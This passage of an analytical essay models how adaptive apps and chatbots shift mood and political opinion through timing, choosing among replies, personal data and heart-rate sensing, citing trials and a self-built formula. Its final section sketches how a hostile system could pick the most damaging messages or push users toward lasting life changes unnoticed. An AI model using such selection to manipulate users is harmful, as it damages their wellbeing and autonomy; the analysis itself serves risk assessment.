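| Therabot | User's messages | Conversation | None reported | Waiting list | 0.58, depression | 4 weeks |
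| Flourish | Mood reports, messages | Conversation, activities | Users' ratings | Waiting list | 0.33, positive feelings | 6 weeks |
| Warm chatbots | User's messages | Warmer replies | Fixed warmth | Cold chatbots | 0.00, emotional health | 4 weeks |
| Chai | User's messages | Best of four replies | Predicted engagement | No selection | About 0.16, returning users | 30 days |

These figures aren't directly comparable, because a waiting list is a much weaker control than random tips. Several of the confidence intervals also include zero. Only StayWell, DIAMANTE and Chai measured the gain from choosing well, and Chai's reward was engagement. Reported effects for some single programs are larger. Alsalloum and colleagues cite effects of 0.50 on depression, 0.61 on anxiety and 0.87 on repetitive negative thinking for Mello, a just-in-time adaptive app, though most of the studies in their review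 were small and used convenience samples.

A future system could have stronger actions, better sensors and more options than any of these. A simple model can estimate its effect, which depends on how those parts combine.

### Choosing when to act

Suppose a message raises mood by 0.2 SD on half of days and lowers it by 0.2 SD on the other half. Sending it every day would have no average effect. A program that always predicted the effect correctly would send the message only on days when it helps, raising mood by 0.1 SD averaged over all days. If the predictions were right 70 percent of the time, the average gain would be only 0.04 SD.

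The model below, constructed here and not taken from the literature, extends this example to effects that follow a bell curve:

gain = m·Φ(m/rs) + rs·φ(m/rs)

- m is the action's average effect over all moments.
- s is the SD of its effect from moment to moment.
- r is the correlation between the effect the program predicts and the true effect.
- Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.
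- φ(x) is the height of that curve at x.

The program acts whenever the predicted effect is positive, which is the case in a share Φ(m/rs) of moments. The first term is the gain from acting equally often at random, and the second is the extra gain from choosing the moments. The model assumes that the program correctly accounts for the error in its predictions. A program that gives too much weight to a poor sensor does worse.

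For the interns, NeCamp's estimates give m = −0.028 mood points and s = 0.074 points. With r = 1, the formula gives a gain of 0.018 points, which matches the earlier result for the best timing rule. With r = 0.4, the program would send messages in 17 percent of weeks, and the gain would be about 0.003 points.

The "perfect" sensor measures only last week's mood, so the SD of 0.074 points excludes any variation in the messages' effect from other causes. If the effect's full SD were 0.3 points, a program that predicted the effect fully would gain 0.106 points, or 0.07 SD, about six times the gain from the "perfect" sensor. We can't tell from the trial whether this extra variation exists.

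Here r measures how well a program predicts a message's effect, which it could do badly even if it read mood perfectly.

Timing adds little to an action that nearly always helps. If m is twice rs, the best timing gains less than 0.01 × rs over acting all the time. This may be why the UCSF patient's implant worked so well even though it delivered its maximum dose on most days.

### Choosing among actions

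A program with several possible actions can also pick the most promising one. If it has ten, with independent effects that average zero, the one it rates highest has an expected effect of

1.54 × r × s

The multiplier of 1.54 is the average of the largest of ten random draws from a standard bell curve. With s = 0.1 SD and r = 0.4, the gain is about 0.06 SD a day. Each extra option adds less than the one before. The multiplier is 0.56 for two actions, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. Similar options add even less, because ten versions of the same advice help little more than one version does.

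*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of choice in three studies with 76,977 British adults. Most of them talked to a chatbot designed to change their mind on one political issue. In some conversations, a second model used the exchange so far to score 12 or 20 possible replies on how persuasive they were likely to be, then sent the one with the highest score.

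Without this selection, openly available models moved opinions by 7.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and selection added another 2.32 points. The leading companies' models moved opinions by 9.8 points without it, and selection added only 0.63. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models' replies varied less, which left less to choose from (a smaller s in the formula).

Conversations averaged seven turns. If the gains from each reply add up, rs was about 0.2 points per reply for the open models and 0.05 for the others. If opinions have an SD of about 25 points, the total gains were about 0.09 and 0.03 SD, close to the model's 0.06. Much of this probably came from finding replies that persuade people in general rather than from adapting to the individual.

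### Carry-over and habituation

Some of today's gain may last until tomorrow. If a fraction a of any change in mood survives to the next day, a program that adds g every day eventually raises mood by

g + ag + a²g + … = g / (1 − a)

With a = 0.4, the 0.06 SD effect of choosing among ten actions grows to about 0.10 SD, nearly all of it within three days. The 0.4 is a guess. Moods on neighbouring days are correlated partly because the same job or illness affects both, so we can't use their correlation to estimate how long a message's effect lasts.

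Changes in opinion seem to last much longer. In the political experiment, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. If the effect faded at a constant rate, a would be about 0.97 and the multiplier about 33. One conversation moved opinions by about 9 points, so daily conversations would eventually move them by nearly 300 points on a 100-point scale, which is impossible. The formula fails for large, lasting effects because opinions can only move so far and later arguments add less than the first.

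People also get used to actions. We can account for this by multiplying the gain by h, the share of the original effect that remains once the novelty has worn off. For the interns, NeCamp found no strong evidence that effects changed over 26 weeks, so h may have been close to 1. People initially found the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging, but that advantage fell to 4 points, which makes h about 0.36. For HeartSteps, h fell to zero within about four weeks.

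The next table applies the model to stronger actions. All three values of s are guesses, because nobody seems to have measured s for conversation or brain stimulation. Each row uses ten actions and r = 0.4.

| Action | Assumed s, in SDs | Gain in one day | With carry-over (a = 0.4) | With carry-over and habituation (h = 0.36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text message | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Conversation | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
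| Brain stimulation | 1.0 | 0.62 | 1.03 | 0.37 |

These gains come from choosing well, and any average effect of the actions would add to them. The gains are proportional to r, so a program with r = 0.8 would gain twice as much as one with r = 0.4. To reach a "large" effect of 0.8 SD through choice alone, without habituation, a program with r = 0.4 would need actions whose effects varied by about 0.8 SD. The effects of ordinary text messages almost certainly don't vary that much, since even StayWell's best category of tip barely raised mood. The effects of conversations might, depending on the day.

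Habituation is also a reason to send fewer messages. If each message reduces the benefit of later ones by a total of 0.05 SD, the program should send one only when the predicted immediate benefit is larger than 0.05 SD. Timing can therefore matter even for an action that nearly always helps.

### Personal data and persuasion

The political experiment also tested how much personal data add to a chatbot's effect. The researchers randomly gave some chatbots the person's initial opinion and reasons, and in the later studies also details such as age, education and party. Chatbots without these data moved opinions by 8.5 points, and having the data added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method of personalising added more than one point.

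This precisely estimates the value of stored facts, but the other chatbots could also adapt to what people wrote during the conversation. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more. Some of that difference may come from answering people's particular objections. But the conversations also lasted about nine minutes, which left room for more facts, and chatbots told to concentrate on facts and evidence were the most persuasive.

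Other findings on personal data are mixed. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites an experiment by Salvi and colleagues as showing that personal data raise the odds of persuasion by 81 percent. But that figure compares GPT-4 given personal data with human debaters, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the data. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one of two studies. Appeals personalised with false information did worse than generic ones in both. A program that uses a wrong profile can therefore do worse than one with no profile.

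All of these profiles stayed the same throughout the conversation. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested something much closer to a closed loop. Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets argued with a chatbot that took the opposite side. In half of the conversations, software sent the chatbot data on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn. Opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side in those conversations than in the others, on a seven-point scale (interval 0.06 to 1.07).

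The chatbot with the readings also had instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, while the other chatbot had neither the readings nor the instructions. The chatbot with the readings asked fewer questions, with a question mark in 68 percent of its replies compared with 92 percent of the other's. The instructions and the blunter style might have persuaded people just as well with made-up readings. Researchers could test this by giving the chatbot the same instructions but another person's heart rate.

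Halfway through the study, Wei and colleagues told participants about the sensing. Participants had rated the sensing chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive than the other chatbot before they were told, and only 0.33 points more persuasive afterwards. Fatigue could also explain the smaller gap, because disclosure always came before the third conversation. Wei and colleagues found no clear evidence that disclosure changed how far participants' opinions moved, so knowing that a program is reading their body may not be enough to protect people.

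### How much people differ in their response

Effects can also vary between people. If a program helps some people and harms others, finding out which group someone belongs to could matter far more than choosing the right hour to deliver it. Such differences can show up as a change in how widely scores spread.

If a drug helps everyone equally, the treated group's scores shift but vary as much as the placebo group's. If some people benefit more than others, and their benefit is unrelated to how they would have done on placebo, the treated group's scores should vary more. Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller (2020), in *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression*, compared the two groups' standard deviations across 169 antidepressant trials covering 58,687 patients. The ratio was 1.00, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.02.

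They conclude that antidepressants probably have nearly the same effect on everyone, about two points on the Hamilton scale, a clinician's rating of depression. This depends heavily on an assumption that the trials can't test. If the people who would improve least on placebo gain most from the drug, the drug pulls the worst results up towards the others, which can cancel the extra spread that differing effects would otherwise add to the results.

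Volkmann and colleagues calculated how much the drug's effect could vary from person to person if the true ratio were 1.02. The SD of the effect could be up to 1.5 points if people's placebo responses and the drug's effect on them were uncorrelated, up to 6.5 points if the correlation were −0.4, and up to 15.5 points if the correlation were perfectly negative.

The timing formula also works for choosing which people to treat, with m = 2 points. If s is 1.5, a doctor who knew every patient's true response could raise the average benefit by only 0.06 points over treating everyone. If s is 6.5, the doctor could raise it by 1.7 points, almost doubling it. But about 38 percent of patients would then do worse on the drug than on placebo, which is hard to believe, so s is probably much closer to 1.5.

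In *Estimating heterogeneity of treatment effect in psychiatric clinical trials*, Siegel, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argue that a drug can help some patients more than others even when improvement is equally spread in the treated and placebo groups. They ranked the patients in each group by improvement and compared those at the same rank. If a drug helps everyone equally, the gap should be the same at every rank. They found uneven gaps in a trial of the antidepressant venlafaxine and in two trials of dasotraline for binge eating, even though the two groups' spreads were nearly equal.

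The repeated result for dasotraline is the best evidence here that responses differ. But the researchers tested 23 treatment groups without correcting for the number of tests, and they assumed bell curves when calculating what chance would produce. The placebo group in one dasotraline trial seemed to have two peaks, which could produce uneven gaps more easily than a bell curve could. Several of the researchers work for Sumitomo Pharma, a drug company that would benefit from identifying who responds.

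Research on antipsychotics shows how much these assumptions matter. According to *Understanding variability*, one team first found that responses varied less on the drugs than on placebo. When the team reanalysed the same 17,202 patients with a different assumption about how drug and placebo effects were related, it found that responses varied more on the drugs.

*Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects* pooled 11 trials of computer-based psychological treatment for depression. The variance in outcomes among treated people was 0.82 times the variance among controls, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.00. A treatment that had the same effect on everyone would leave the variance unchanged, so if the ratio really is 0.82, the effect must vary between people, with an SD at least 0.09 times the controls' SD. The simplest explanation is that people who would otherwise have done worst gained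 most. *Leveraging Single-Case Experimental Designs to Promote Personalized Psychological Treatment* cites meta-analyses that found considerable differences in how people respond to psychotherapy for depression.

These studies measure differences between people, not the differences between moments that s represents in the timing formula. As with the interns, if the only differences were between people, a program would have little reason to monitor anyone all day.

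### Harm to a few people

Suppose a program lowers the mood of 1 percent of its users by a full SD and doesn't affect the others. The average falls by 0.01 SD. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, a trial needs about

15.7 / d²

people in each group, or 157,000 for a difference of 0.01. None of the mood trials in the table came near that size. If the other 99 percent also gained 0.01 SD each, the average would not change at all, and no trial that compared only averages could find the harm.

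The narrowest intervals so far do not rule out large harm to a small share of users. The lower limit for the average effect of warm chatbots on emotional health was −0.05 SD, which could mean that 5 percent of users lost 1 SD and the rest were unaffected.

Counting people with very low scores requires a smaller sample than comparing averages only if the harm is severe. If 1 percent of users lose 3 SDs, detecting this by comparing averages takes about 17,000 people per group, while counting those more than two SDs below the mean takes about 6,000. If they lose only 1 SD, counting takes more people than comparing averages.

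Knowing in advance who is at risk helps far more. A trial that enrolled only the affected 1 percent would need about 16 people per group to detect a loss of 1 SD. So researchers who suspect that a chatbot harms, for example, people with a history of psychosis would learn much more from a small, carefully supervised trial in that group than from a very large trial of ordinary users.

### Stronger or hostile systems

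Most of these trials tested weak actions meant to help, so their results can't set an upper limit on the effect of a system that acts all day with stronger actions, or of one that aims to harm. Such a system would differ from the tested ones in several terms of the model, and the trials provide more evidence about some terms than others.

A better sensor could raise r from 0.4 to at most 1, multiplying the gain from choosing among actions by up to 2.5. Choosing from a thousand messages written by a language model, instead of ten, would roughly double it again. With both changes and s still at 0.1 SD, the long-run gain before habituation would rise from 0.10 to 0.54 SD, nearly as large as Therabot's effect. The real gain would be much smaller, because this estimate assumes that the thousand messages have unrelated effects and that all of them are predicted perfectly. Selecting for high predicted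 scores can also favor options the predictor overrates, as happened with Meta's failed chatbot version.

A program could have a larger effect by acting all day. If an action raises mood by 0.2 SD for one hour, using it once barely changes the day's average. Using it every hour would keep mood 0.2 SD higher all day if people didn't get used to it, but they probably would, so h would fall as the number of actions rose. The trials provide little evidence about h for a program that can say something new every time.

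The objection is largely right about stronger actions, which change m and s. A trial of one-line tips provides almost no information about the effect of a long conversation with a trusted assistant, so it can't replace measuring that effect directly.

Some actions also have much more carry-over. If an assistant persuades someone to leave a job or stop seeing a friend, the effect on mood may last for years, so *a* could be close to 1. Most people in the GPT-4o advice trial said they had followed its advice, and there was no lasting gain in wellbeing. But that trial didn't test advice intended to harm.

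The formula for choosing among actions works in reverse for a system that aims to harm, so the worst of ten messages would lower mood by as much as the best would raise it. But the average effect, m, would probably change too. It is near zero for well-meant tips, but would presumably be clearly negative for insults or false bad news. Mood also has more room to fall than to rise, since its average is usually nearer the top of the scale, as it was for the interns. However, people can mute or delete something that makes them miserable, so a harmful system could act for long only if they didn't notice the harm or couldn't easily leave.

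Researchers could measure how much choosing among replies improves a user's mood without building a dangerous system. An assistant could write ten helpful replies, predict which would help most, and randomly send either that reply or one of the other nine. Users would rate their mood an hour later, and researchers would compare the average ratings after the two kinds of reply. Detecting a gain of 0.06 standard deviations would take about 8,700 conversations, or nine from each of roughly a thousand people.
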